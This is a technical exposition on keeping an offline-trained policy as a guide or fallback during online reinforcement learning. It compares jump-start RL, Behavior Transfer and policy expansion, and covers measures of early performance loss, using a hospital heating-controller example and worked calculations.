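# Keeping an offline-trained policy as guide or fallback during online learning

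## The two policies and three ways to measure early losses

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program in two phases. The program first learns only from recorded data, such as years of logs from a machine run by people or older software. It then takes over the machine and keeps learning from live experience. The recorded phase should save much live practice, but in many experiments performance falls soon after the program takes over, sometimes to well below its level when live learning began. One family of designs addresses this by keeping the policy from the recorded phase intact while a second policy learns beside it. Whether that works depends partly on how one measures losses, and researchers use measures that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same run.

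### A heating controller that learns from logs

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) uses a hospital's heating and cooling system as its example of a setting where a sharp fall in performance would be unacceptable. The same example can be used to define the terms. Suppose that every ten minutes the controller reads a state s, which consists of room temperatures, the weather outside and the hour. It picks an action a, such as how far to open each valve, then receives a reward r and reads a new state. The reward is a number that might add points for comfortable wards and subtract them for fuel. One complete run is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon H. If an episode is one day, H is 144. The controller's rule for picking actions is its policy π, which gives a probability for each action in each state.

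The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy's expected return, written V(π) here, is its average return over the randomness in the weather and in the policy's own choices.

Most algorithms in this field also train a critic, a learned estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this value recursively as the immediate reward r plus the average value of the policy's next action, discounted by γ. Training therefore pulls Q(s,a) toward r + γQ(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The critic learns largely from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping,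 and an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

Online reinforcement learning alternates between acting and updating. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy without controlling the building, from a fixed set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that some other policy collected, here perhaps the caretakers and an old timer. Fine-tuning then runs the learned policy in the same building and updates it on the new experience, sometimes mixed with the old logs.

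### The initial drop

Suppose nobody in the logs ever shut the boiler down on a frosty night. The critic, usually a neural network, still outputs a value for the building with its boiler off on such a night, but nothing in the logs has corrected that value. If it is too high, it does no harm until the controller shuts the boiler down once while exploring. The update then credits the shutdown with the inflated value of what follows, the policy starts to prefer shutdowns, and the wards get cold until enough poor returns have lowered the estimate. Wang and colleagues work through a small abstract version of this example. Besides overestimation, they list two other explanations from the literature: forgetting, in which updates damage what the network had learned, and distribution shift, in which live data differ so much from the logs that bootstrapping errors become severe.

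Underestimating values can do similar damage. Many offline algorithms deliberately assign low values to actions missing from the logs. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced how those low values spread to the estimates for live experience once training no longer includes the old data, a process they call a "downward spiral". On a simulated kitchen task, two standard offline algorithms fell to nearly 0% success and did not recover during fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues distinguish unlearning, an initial fall that may be followed by recovery, from forgetting, where recovery becomes nearly impossible. They think some unlearning may be unavoidable, because on a task with rare rewards a small change in action can determine whether the policy succeeds. Here, "initial drop" covers both cases and means a fall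 in return below the offline policy's level early in online learning.

Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites a policy that was performing acceptably, so that policy is gone by the time bad returns reveal the damage. Keeping the updates close to the recorded behaviour helps. In *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a strong constraint of this kind prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow. Saving a copy of the original policy seems to avoid this trade-off, because the copy takes little memory and cannot degrade, and the other policy can still change quickly.

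However, saving a copy of the old policy does not by itself prevent losses. The new policy has to act in order to learn, and every step it takes can lose reward. Switching back does not always undo the loss either. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that exploration may lead to a state very different from the one the old policy would have reached, and that good performance may be hard to recover from there even after switching back. If the new controller lets the wards go cold overnight, the old one takes over a cold hospital, a condition the logs may not cover.

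### What the saved copy is for

From here on, the retained policy is the one trained on recorded data and kept available during online learning, and the new policy is the one updated with live experience. A hand-over rule determines which of them acts, and the resulting behaviour is the combined policy. Designs differ considerably in how they use the retained policy.

The offline-trained policy can be a guide, which acts first in each episode and then hands over to the new policy. For example, the old controller might run the building until ten at night and leave the last two hours to the new one, with the hand-over moving earlier as long as results hold up. Jump-start reinforcement learning works this way. Wang and colleagues explain that a mistake does less damage near the end of an episode, when little of it remains, than near the start, when it can carry the agent into unfamiliar states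 for the rest of the episode.

Policy expansion, by contrast, treats the retained policy as an equal candidate and reserves no time for it. Both policies propose an action at each step, and the critic's estimates set the odds of choosing each one. In the boiler example, if the critic overrates a shutdown, the rule will favour that proposal over a better action from the retained policy.

A fallback policy takes over only when a test rules out the new policy. The test may be based on how much data there is about the current state, or on whether the learner has built up enough margin relative to the old policy's performance to take a risk. The protection therefore depends on how good the test is and how well the old policy behaves in the states where it has to take over.

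### Return while learning, return when tested

The hospital's patients live through every episode, including those in which the controller explores, so they are affected by the return that the combined policy earns while it learns. Researchers often instead run the current policy for several extra episodes at intervals and plot the average return. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the first quantity online returns and the second offline returns (a term unrelated to offline data), and warns that their curves can look similar to anyone who does not read the description carefully. Offline returns measure how well the current policy would do if learning stopped and somebody deployed it, but they don't measure how the agent performs during learning.

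With two policies, test results can be worse or better than the building's actual performance during learning. A test of the new policy alone may look worse because it leaves out the hours when the retained policy was in control. A test that switches off exploratory actions may look better.

Some figures leave out performance during fine-tuning. A bar chart in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each algorithm's performance just after offline training and again after 0.8 million steps of fine-tuning. It shows a lasting loss for one algorithm, implicit Q-learning, which ended significantly below its starting level on two simulated locomotion tasks. But an agent that collapsed for the first 100,000 steps and then recovered could have the same bars as one whose performance never dropped.

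### Three measures of early loss

Wang and colleagues use the worst relative drop:

(lowest return − starting return) / starting return

The starting return comes from running the fixed offline policy, and the lowest return is the smallest one the agent collects during fine-tuning. The measure is simple and reflects the worst day, but not how many bad days there were. Because it uses the minimum of individual returns, an unusually cold day can register as a drop even when the policy has not changed. The ratio also stops making sense if the starting return is near zero or negative.

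Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure loss as a difference instead of a ratio. They use the expected return of each successive policy, which in principle removes the effect of luck in single episodes. They also use a different baseline, the higher of the offline policy's return and the average return in the dataset. A controller that learned poorly from good logs would therefore show a loss before its first online update.

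A cumulative limit asks about the running total. Garcelon and colleagues require that at every moment the learner has earned at least a fixed share of what a known baseline policy would have earned in the same time. For episodes, with baseline π_b and tolerance α, the condition is

V(π₁) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π_b), for every k.

These are expected returns. Garcelon and colleagues rejected a limit on the rewards actually received, because an unlucky run could break it even under the best policy. Allowing for luck would require slack that grows with the square root of elapsed time. Under the cumulative limit, an episode at the baseline's level creates a margin, since it adds the full V(π_b) to the learner's total but only (1 − α)V(π_b) to the required minimum. Later episodes can use that margin for exploration.

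Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, consider it too lenient to let good episodes offset bad ones. They require V(π_k) to stay above a threshold in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole of learning. Their motivation is that a robot learning to walk should not be damaged in any episode, since earlier good episodes do not repair it. An algorithm therefore has to limit its risk within each episode.

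Suppose the baseline has an expected return of 80 per episode, the learner's expected returns over five episodes are 80, 80, 60, 90 and 100, and both limits are 10%.

| Episode | Learner's return | Learner's total | Cumulative floor | Per-episode floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 144 | 72 |
| 3 | 60 | 220 | 216 | 72 |
| 4 | 90 | 310 | 288 | 72 |
| 5 | 100 | 410 | 360 | 72 |

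The worst relative drop is (60 − 80)/80, a fall of 25%. The learner meets the cumulative limit after every episode, but only narrowly after the third, when its total is 220 and the minimum is 216. It breaks the per-episode limit in the third episode, scoring 60 when the minimum is 72.

The cumulative limit also depends on the order of the episodes. If the 60 comes in the first episode, the worst drop is still 25%, but the learner breaks the cumulative limit immediately. The learner can also build up a worrying amount of credit. After a hundred episodes at 80, it could earn nothing for eleven episodes in a row and still meet the 10% cumulative limit, because its total of 8,000 would exceed the required 7,992. In the hospital, that could mean eleven days without heat. A learner that stays within the per-episode limit also stays within the cumulative limit at the same percentage, but one that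 meets the cumulative limit can still break the per-episode limit.

### Guarantees from recorded data

The baseline also figures in a promise that one can ask for before the new policy acts at all. Safe policy improvement means producing a policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to

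Pr( V(π_new) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the margin and δ the permitted chance of failure. With a baseline worth 80, ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, the method has to deliver a policy worth at least 72 with a probability of at least 95%.

Safe policy improvement does not guarantee an improvement. Galesloot and colleagues note that ζ is slack, so the new policy need not improve on the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls the same quantity the admissible performance loss. "Safe" is also relative to the baseline, which is assumed to be acceptable. The guarantee compares the two policies' returns, so if the baseline neglects one ward, the new policy may do the same.

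The guarantee usually concerns one policy, which an algorithm computes from one fixed dataset. Online learning produces a long sequence of policies, and a guarantee about the final one does not limit the losses from earlier ones. To cover early losses, the guarantee would have to hold for every policy the agent uses, making it similar to the per-episode limit of Li, Huang and colleagues. Galesloot and colleagues describe the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitively large. A well-known practical method therefore returns to the baseline where coverage is low, meaning that the dataset contains few visits to the relevant state-action pairs.

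Off-policy evaluation is the more modest task of estimating how well a policy would do from data that other policies collected. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) explains that this is useful when a policy chooses medical treatments or a student's curriculum, because trying out a bad one can be costly or dangerous. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compares existing methods. One common method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a critic for the candidate policy on the recorded transitions and averages the critic's estimates over the starting states. The resulting estimate becomes a guarantee only with a bound on its error.

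*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) applies such estimates during live learning to keep an agent within a cumulative limit. It also identifies a weakness of purely offline guarantees, which depend on the baseline having explored enough. If the logs contain no example of running the boiler gently through the night, they give no sound basis for estimating what a controller that does so would earn.

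## Jump-start reinforcement learning: the old policy acts first, then hands over

In jump-start reinforcement learning, the old policy, or guide, acts for the first h steps of an H-step episode, and the new policy acts for the remaining H − h. At first h is close to H, and it shrinks in stages until the new policy controls the whole episode. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues built the method in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to speed up learning on tasks where a policy starting from scratch rarely finds any reward. Wang and colleagues later tested whether it prevents an early drop in performance, and they note that it was not designed to. Still, it looks like a cautious way to begin, since the new policy at first controls only the end of each episode.

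Jump-start reinforcement learning was developed for cases where an engineer has a usable policy, such as a hand-written script or a network trained to copy demonstrations, but no critic to go with it. In *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, Uchendu and Xiao (2022) copied a policy into a new learner and continued training it in a simulated maze with a randomly initialized critic. Performance dropped at once and did not recover, because the critic's arbitrary estimates drove updates that erased what the policy could do. Jump-start instead keeps the old policy as a guide and never updates it, so a bad critic cannot damage it. Uchendu and Xiao require only that the guide choose actions from observations and do better than random exploration, so it could even be a live human operator.

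### How the hand-over moves

In the heating controller example, a day has 144 ten-minute steps. If the planned guide lengths begin 132, 120, 108, the old controller runs the building until ten at night in the first stage, and the new one runs the last twelve steps. The agent stores every transition and uses the data to update the new policy and its critic. It also periodically measures the return of the combined policy. Once that return reaches a threshold β, the hand-over moves to eight in the evening. It keeps moving earlier in this way until it reaches midnight at the start of the day, when h is 0 and the guide no longer acts.

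The new policy has only a little to learn at each stage. When it first takes over at eight, it only has to get the building to a state from which it has already learned to finish the day. Some earlier methods create a similar progression by placing a simulator in chosen states, which can't be done with a real building. Here the guide reaches the starting states by controlling the building. These states also vary from one episode to the next, which Uchendu and colleagues expect to make the learning more robust.

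The paper's pseudocode loops over the list of guide lengths. As written, it moves to the next length whether or not the test succeeds, but the accompanying text makes clear that the agent should stay at a stage until the combined policy reaches the threshold. Neither the text nor the pseudocode includes a step that lengthens h again. If returns collapse after the hand-over moves to eight o'clock, training continues with that hand-over time until they recover. An operator would have to add a rule to return the evening to the old controller.

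Uchendu and colleagues also tried a variant that picks h at random from the list for each episode and needs no test. With this variant, the new controller might run the building for the entire first day of training.

The new policy can start warm, with copies of the guide's policy and critic networks, or cold, with untrained networks. Which worked better depended on the recorded data. In a medium-sized simulated maze with 100,000 recorded transitions, the staged version scored about 87 out of 100 from a cold start and 22 from a warm one. In a large maze with a million transitions, it scored 63 from a cold start and 72 from a warm one. The main results all use cold starts. In the hospital, a cold start would mean that an untrained network sets the valves for the last two hours of each of the first few days.

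### Three settings

A user has to choose the first guide length H₁, the number of stages n and the threshold β. Uchendu and colleagues set H₁ to the average number of steps the guide needs to solve the task alone. They then shorten the guide length h by H₁/n at each stage, starting from H₁ − H₁/n. Even in the first stage, the new policy can control more than H₁/n steps, because an episode can run longer than the guide's average. For example, if the guide averages 60 steps, n is 6 and episodes may last 100 steps, then h starts at 50, and the new policy controls half of any episode that runs to the limit.

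They chose n by starting with one stage per time step and reducing the number until the agent got stuck at some stage. They then kept the smallest n that still let it solve every stage, though they tried only a few values. This makes the jumps as large as the learner can manage, which helps it learn quickly, but it requires some trial runs to fail.

The paper's appendix describes a moving threshold, although the pseudocode appears to use a fixed score. The agent evaluates the combined policy every 10,000 steps on the maze and hand-manipulation tasks, averaging the last five evaluations, and every 1,000 steps on the grasping tasks, averaging the last three. It moves to the next stage if this average is within a set percentage of the best previous average.

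The test therefore compares the learner with its own past results. The guide's return affects the comparison only to the extent that early evaluations, when the guide still takes most of the actions, happen to reflect it. If the combined policy performs badly from the first evaluation, its past results are low and easy to match. A learner that has scored zero every time would pass every test, since zero is within any percentage of zero. The evaluations also need an environment to run in, and in a hospital they would take up days of real operation.

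Uchendu and colleagues tested the effect of the tolerance on one large maze, with ten stages and five million training steps. They conclude that a larger tolerance lowers the final reward, because the agent moves on before it has mastered a stage. Their results support this only for the largest tolerance. Averaged over three window lengths for the moving average, the final rewards were about 70 with no tolerance, 70 with 5% and 54 with 15%. Each combination of tolerance and window length was run only once, and for two of the three tolerances, the final rewards differ by more than 20 points between runs.

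### The combination lock

The theoretical case for a guide starts with a task where random exploration fails. Uchendu and colleagues adapt an example from 1993, a lock with H steps and two actions at each step. One action leads to the next correct state, and the other to a dead end that lasts for the rest of the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly at all H steps and 0 otherwise.

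A learner that uses ε-greedy exploration usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. If all its estimates start at zero, every action ties for best and the learner picks each with probability 1/2. It gets no information until it opens the lock, which it does with probability 1/2^H on each try. That takes about 2^H tries on average, or 1,024 for ten steps and over a million for twenty.

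A guide that makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step opens a ten-step lock in about 35% of episodes. In the first stage, it acts for nine steps and reaches the last correct state in 39% of episodes, leaving the new policy to choose between two actions. Choosing at random, the new policy first opens the lock after about five episodes on average. In the next stage, it already knows the last action and has one more to find. If it keeps each correct action after one success, the ten stages take about 34 episodes. The guide reduces the work by replacing one search among 1,024 sequences with ten choices between two actions. This is a rough estimate that does not come from the paper, and a real learner would need more repetitions.

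Some exploration methods solve such locks without a guide by giving the agent a bonus for trying what it is uncertain about. Uchendu and colleagues accept that these methods are efficient in theory, but object that the bonus requires an estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to get from the large neural networks that process camera images.

### What the theorem says about the guide

The guide in the lock helps because it reaches the right states. Uchendu and colleagues turn this into an assumption. Let d*ₕ(s) be the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and dᵍₕ(s) the same probability for the guide. They assume a constant C such that

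d*ₕ(s) / dᵍₕ(s) ≤ C for every state s and step h.

The guide therefore has to visit every state on the optimal route at least 1/C as often as the optimal policy does. (The general version applies this to features of the state that retain everything relevant to choosing actions.) A guide that is right 90% of the time reaches the last correct state 39% of the time, so C is about 2.6. For a guide that tosses a coin at each step, C is 512, so the exponential difficulty returns in the size of C.

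Theory for purely offline learning commonly assumes that the recorded behaviour covers the optimal state-action pairs. Here the guide only has to reach the states in those pairs. For example, a guide that makes the first nine choices in the lock correctly but always gets the tenth wrong never receives a reward, yet it has C = 1, the best possible value.

Theorem A.3 concerns a simplified version of the algorithm, which first learns a policy for the last step of the episode, using T/H of the T training episodes. It then fixes that policy and learns one for the step before, and so on back to the start. At each stage, the guide acts until step h, the agent tries an action, and the policies already learned for the later steps finish the episode. The algorithm only has to learn which action to take at step h, where the reward is the total earned from that step to the end of the episode. This is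 a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward.

Contextual bandits are well understood, so the proof can rely on known results for them. Let f(n, R) be a bandit learner's average shortfall per round after n rounds with rewards of up to R. (Uchendu and colleagues write their assumption in terms of total regret, but the rates they insert shrink as rounds accumulate, so f has to be an average.) The theorem then says that the final policy π satisfies

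V(π*) − V(π) ≤ C · [ f(T/H, H) + f(T/H, H − 1) + … + f(T/H, 1) ],

where π* is an optimal policy. There is one term for each step of the episode.

### The performance difference lemma

The proof has to turn one-step errors into a statement about whole episodes. It does so with the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For two policies π* and π it states that

V(π*) − V(π) = Σₕ E[ Qₕ(s, π*(s)) − Qₕ(s, π(s)) ],

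where s is a state that π* reaches at step h and Qₕ(s, a) is the true value of taking action a there and following π afterwards.

One way to see why it holds is to imagine an episode in which π* acts first and then hands over to π. The return is V(π) if the hand-over comes before the first step and V(π*) if it comes after the last. Moving the hand-over one step later changes only the action at that step, in a state that π* has reached, and π finishes the episode either way. The expression in brackets is the resulting change in return, and the changes for all the steps add up to V(π*) − V(π).

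Suppose π makes the right choice at every step of the lock except steps 1 and 5. Correcting step 1 gains nothing, because π still fails at step 5, so the first term is 0. Correcting step 5 after four right choices by π* opens the lock, so the fifth term is 1. The other terms are 0, so the sum is 1, which is the difference between opening the lock and not opening it.

When the simplified algorithm trains step h, it has already fixed every later step, so the value of an action at step h no longer changes. The bandit learner therefore works on the same quantity that appears in the lemma. The proof first replaces π*'s action with the best action for this bandit problem, which can only make the gap larger. The lemma averages over states that the optimal policy visits, but the bandit learner trained on states that the guide visits. Since the gap at each state is now never negative, the coverage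 assumption lets the proof switch to the guide's states by multiplying by C. The bandit result then bounds each term.

With ε-greedy exploration, S states and A actions, the bound has the order of

C · H^(7/3) · (S·A/T)^(1/3).

Halving the bound requires eight times as many episodes. The number of episodes needed for a given gap grows with the seventh power of the horizon H, which is polynomial and so far smaller than 2^H when the horizon is long enough. But if we compare only the horizon factors, H⁷ is larger than 2^H for every horizon from 2 to 36 steps. The bound covers the worst case, and a learner may do much better, but the theorem does not guarantee fast learning on a short task.

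The algorithm in the experiments, unlike the one in the theorem, updates the new policy at all steps after the hand-over and learns with a bootstrapping critic. Uchendu and colleagues conjecture that this version still works when the coverage assumption holds only in part, and they leave the analysis to future work.

Even for the simplified version, the theorem bounds only how far the final policy is from optimal. The bound doesn't include the returns earned during the T training episodes or the guide's own return. The guide that always fails at the tenth step satisfies the assumption perfectly, yet a learner could match its return without ever opening the lock. Conversely, a guide with good returns can violate the assumption. Suppose the old heating controller keeps every ward comfortable by heating early, while the best policy lets the building cool further before dawn. The old controller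 would be an excellent baseline, but it never visits those cooler states, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### What the schedule itself limits

Uchendu and colleagues give no bound on losses during learning. A simple one follows from the schedule, by arithmetic that is not in their paper. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, without discounting, and every episode starts afresh. For the first h steps the combined policy is the guide, so on average it earns exactly what the guide would. In the remaining H − h steps the worst outcome is that the guide would have earned 1 each time and the new policy earns 0. Hence

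V(guide) − V(combined policy) ≤ H − h.

This holds however bad the new policy is and doesn't depend on the critic. If the old heating controller earns 120 points a day, handing over at ten at night loses at most 12 points on average, which is within a 10% limit for each episode.

The protection fades as h shrinks. Suppose H = 10, each step can lose at most 1, and each stage lasts m episodes. The new policy controls one step in the first stage, two in the second, and all ten in the last, so the worst total loss is m(1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55m. If the new policy took over immediately, it could lose 10 in each of the 10m episodes, or 100m in total. The schedule therefore cuts the worst-case loss by 45%, and the reduction approaches half for longer horizons. The loss falls further only if the new policy learns something before its share grows, and the threshold tests this only against the learner's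 own record.

The random variant has the same worst-case total on average, since a random draw from the ten stages also gives the new policy an average of 5.5 steps per episode. But it could lose all 10 points in the first episode, when the new policy has had the least training. The order of the stages therefore affects early losses, regardless of its effect on the final score.

The bound is weakest on the tasks the method was designed for. When all the reward comes at the end of the episode, one mistake after the hand-over can lose the guide's entire return, even if only one step remains. In the lock with the 90% guide, success falls from 35% to 19% as soon as an untrained new policy takes over just the final choice. Uchendu and Xiao describe a similar simulated task in which the agent is rewarded only for opening a door completely.

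The calculation also assumes that each episode starts afresh. This holds for a maze that is reset after each attempt, but not for a hospital where each episode is a day. If the new controller leaves the wards cold at the end of one day, the guide starts the next day with cold wards and gets a lower return. The calculation would leave out that loss because it assumes the guide gets its usual return.

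### Scores after fine-tuning

The experiments, like the theorem, mostly concern performance at the end of learning. Uchendu and colleagues used a public benchmark with two groups of difficult tasks. In one group, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and in the other, a robot hand has to manipulate objects. For these tasks, they trained both the guide and the new policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that avoids estimating values for actions missing from the data. They scored the agents after one million online steps and averaged the scores over twenty runs.

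They also simulated a robot arm that picks objects out of bins using camera images. Here the guide was a network trained to copy successful demonstrations, and the new policy learned with an online algorithm called QT-Opt. Training lasted up to 100,000 steps, with three runs each.

| Task | Recorded data | Same learner without a guide | Jump-start, in stages | Jump-start, random h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
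| Large maze ("play" version) | 100,000 transitions | 2.6 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Medium maze ("play" version) | 1 million transitions | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Opening a door | 100,000 transitions | 50.2 | 28.5 | 24.3 |
| Grasping any object | 20 demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The first three rows show scores on the benchmark's normalised scale, and the last row shows the proportion of successful grasps.

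The guide helped most when data were limited but sufficient to train a guide that could make some progress on the task. With only 1,000 transitions, every method scored zero in the medium and large mazes. With a million, ordinary fine-tuning worked well and jump-start added little. The pattern was similar for grasping. A policy copied from 20 demonstrations succeeded 19% of the time, and the agent that used it as a guide reached 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, the same learner reached 93% without a guide and 95% with one.

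On the door task, by contrast, jump-start ended far below ordinary fine-tuning, which overwrites the old policy. The runs with a guide also varied more, with a standard deviation of 19.5 against 2.5 without one. The cold start may be part of the problem, since a warm start raised jump-start's average to 38.7, but that is still well below fine-tuning's 50.2.

These are final scores, so they do not show whether performance fell early on. The grasping experiments include learning curves, and Uchendu and colleagues report that the staged version learned faster than the random one at first, but both ended at a similar level. They therefore suggest that the largest benefit comes from the good states the guide reaches, rather than the order in which the learner sees them. This conclusion is about learning speed, and the calculation above gives a reason not to extend it to early losses.

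Another grasping experiment shows that a poor guide can still help. The guide had learned to pick up any object, and the new task was to pick up one particular object. The guide chose the right one only about 5% of the time, by luck, but it brought the gripper to objects. Learning with it went much better than learning without a guide, and slightly worse than learning with a guide trained for the actual task. This fits the theorem, since the guide reached useful states even though it usually chose the wrong object. The same policy would be almost useless as a baseline for judging losses because it succeeds so rarely.

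Uchendu and colleagues name several limits that stem from the guide. The new policy can inherit biases from the guide or the data behind it, and in robotics a misguided policy could cause physical harm. A deliberately bad guide may even make learning slower than random exploration. For example, if the guide stands still in a small maze, the agent spends the first part of every episode at the entrance, which holds back learning until the last stage is over.

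### An earlier alternative: random stretches under the old policy

Jump-start always uses the guide at the beginning of an episode. Two years before jump-start was published at a conference, Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) proposed Behavior Transfer in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*. This method can use the old policy at any time. As in jump-start, the old policy stays fixed, but it need not have been trained for the task. In their experiments, it had learned to explore Atari video games without access to the score.

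The agent uses the old policy in two ways. At any step, it may with some probability begin a stretch of consecutive steps under the old policy, which Campos and colleagues call a flight. The new policy can also select an extra action that follows the old policy for a single step, when the critic rates that action highest.

Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to robot tasks. Following the original, they drew the length n of each flight at random, with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of flights last a single step, 6% last ten or more, and one in 160 lasts a hundred or more. When no flight was under way, their agent had a 10% chance of starting one at each step.

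On twelve games, Behavior Transfer reached a median score of 368, where 100 is human level, compared with 196 for the same learner with ε-greedy exploration. Without either the flights or the extra action, the median was 224, so most of the gain required both. The new policy chose the extra action most often early in training and less often as it improved. This choice depended on the critic's estimates, not on a schedule.

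Campos and colleagues also changed the rules of two games so that the old policy's habits earned little or lost points. In one version of Ms Pacman, the agent scored only for eating ghosts and lost points for the dots it ate on the way. Behavior Transfer still did better than learning without the old policy. The old policy helps here by moving the agent purposefully, even though calling it can lower the return at that moment. This role is nearly the opposite of a fallback's, which is to perform well when it acts.

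Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Behavior Transfer, assumes the old policy can begin a flight in any state and still behave sensibly. The old policy may have to continue from wherever the new one has taken the agent. Garcelon and colleagues raised the same difficulty about switching back. Jump-start depends less on this assumption, because its guide begins in the ordinary starting states and the new policy acts only afterwards.

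Zhang and colleagues compared jump-start with ordinary fine-tuning on fifteen maze and locomotion tasks, using the full recorded datasets and one million online steps. Jump-start did better on some tasks, but overall the two methods ended at about the same level. Their version of jump-start reduced h linearly from the full episode to zero without testing performance, so it lacked the safeguard of the threshold. Uchendu and colleagues had also found little benefit in the mazes when they used the full datasets.

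In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the rewards from the recorded data, so the old policy could only copy the recorded behaviour, good and bad. Jump-start did worse with this weaker guide, probably because it relies on the guide to reach useful states. Behavior Transfer matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning, and they suggest the difference may be that it follows the old policy for shorter stretches.

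## Policy expansion: both policies propose an action and a critic chooses

Jump-start gives the old policy a set part of each episode, and Behavior Transfer uses it for random stretches. Policy expansion, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, chooses between the old and new policies at every step, using the critic's estimates of the actions they propose. The old policy is still a candidate when training ends, so the finished controller consists of both policies and the critic.

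### The selection rule

Suppose it is three in the morning in the hospital and freezing outside. The old controller proposes opening the valves 40%, and the new one proposes shutting the boiler down. The critic gives each proposal a value, Q_old and Q_new, and the agent takes the new policy's action with probability

p = exp(Q_new/α) / [exp(Q_old/α) + exp(Q_new/α)].

This is a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. The user sets the temperature α, which must be positive. At a high temperature, the two proposals are nearly equally likely to be chosen, while at a low one the proposal with the higher estimate is almost always chosen. Both policies propose again ten minutes later, so control can switch between them many times in a night.

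Zhang and colleagues derive the rule from a trade-off between value and variety. For two given proposals, they look for the p that maximises

p·Q_new + (1 − p)·Q_old + α·H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest at p = 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = (Q_new − Q_old)/α,

which rearranges to the softmax above. The derivation takes the critic's numbers as given, so it shows that the rule makes good use of the estimates, not that the estimates are right.

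The choice between the two proposals depends only on the difference between the critic's estimates, so an error does harm only if it favours one proposal over the other. If the critic overrates every action on a frosty night by 20 points, the odds of choosing each proposal don't change.

### What carries over from offline training

When online learning begins, the algorithm freezes the offline policy's parameters, carries over the critic and keeps training it. It draws training batches from both the offline data and the new experience.

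In the pseudocode, the new policy has its own parameters rather than a copy of the old policy's, and only the critic is trained in both the offline and online phases. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online*, describe the new policy as randomly initialized. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes this because including an untrained policy typically makes performance at the start of fine-tuning lower than an offline-trained policy could achieve alone.

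The new policy can still learn from the old one. In the main version, both phases use implicit Q-learning. Each update takes states from the data, has the combined policy pick an action in each, and makes the new policy more likely to choose that action, with more weight on actions that the critic rates well above the value it estimates for the state. The new controller therefore learns to imitate the old controller's valve settings where the critic rates them highest, and can move away from them elsewhere.

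Implicit Q-learning trains without values for actions missing from the data, but the selection rule needs a value for every action the new policy proposes. Early on, the new policy is an untrained network, and its proposals may be unlike anything in the logs. The rule then relies on the critic's values for the actions about which offline training gave it the least information.

### What a wrong estimate does

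Suppose α = 1 and the true values of the old and new policies' proposed actions are 10 and 6. If the critic estimates both correctly, the agent takes the new action with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. If the critic wrongly estimates the new action's value as 11, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Freezing the old policy preserves the actions it proposes, but an error in the critic can still make the agent much less likely to take them.

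The average loss per decision rises from 0.07 (1.8% of the 4-point gap) to 2.9 (73% of it). Even in the lower-loss case, if the same estimates held all day, the new policy would act in 2.6 of the 144 steps on average, and at least once on 93% of days. Those steps could fall at any hour, whereas jump-start confines an untrained policy to the end of the episode.

Lowering the temperature helps only if the critic ranks the proposals correctly. Zhang and colleagues set 1/α to 10 for maze tasks and 3 for locomotion, which favors the higher-rated action much more strongly than in the example. The sample commands published with their code also use 10 for a locomotion task. With these values, the probabilities of taking the new action would be as follows.

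| Critic's estimates | α = 1 | α = 1/3 | α = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 10, new 6 | 1.8% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |
| Old 10, new 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Old 10, new 11 | 73% | 95% | 99.995% |

The middle row matters at the start of online learning because a critic that scores both proposals equally chooses the untrained policy's action half the time, at any temperature.

Poor returns eventually correct the critic's overestimate of an action, but an underestimate can last longer because the agent rarely takes the action and so collects little evidence about it. Underestimates don't lower performance below the old policy's level, but they hold back improvement.

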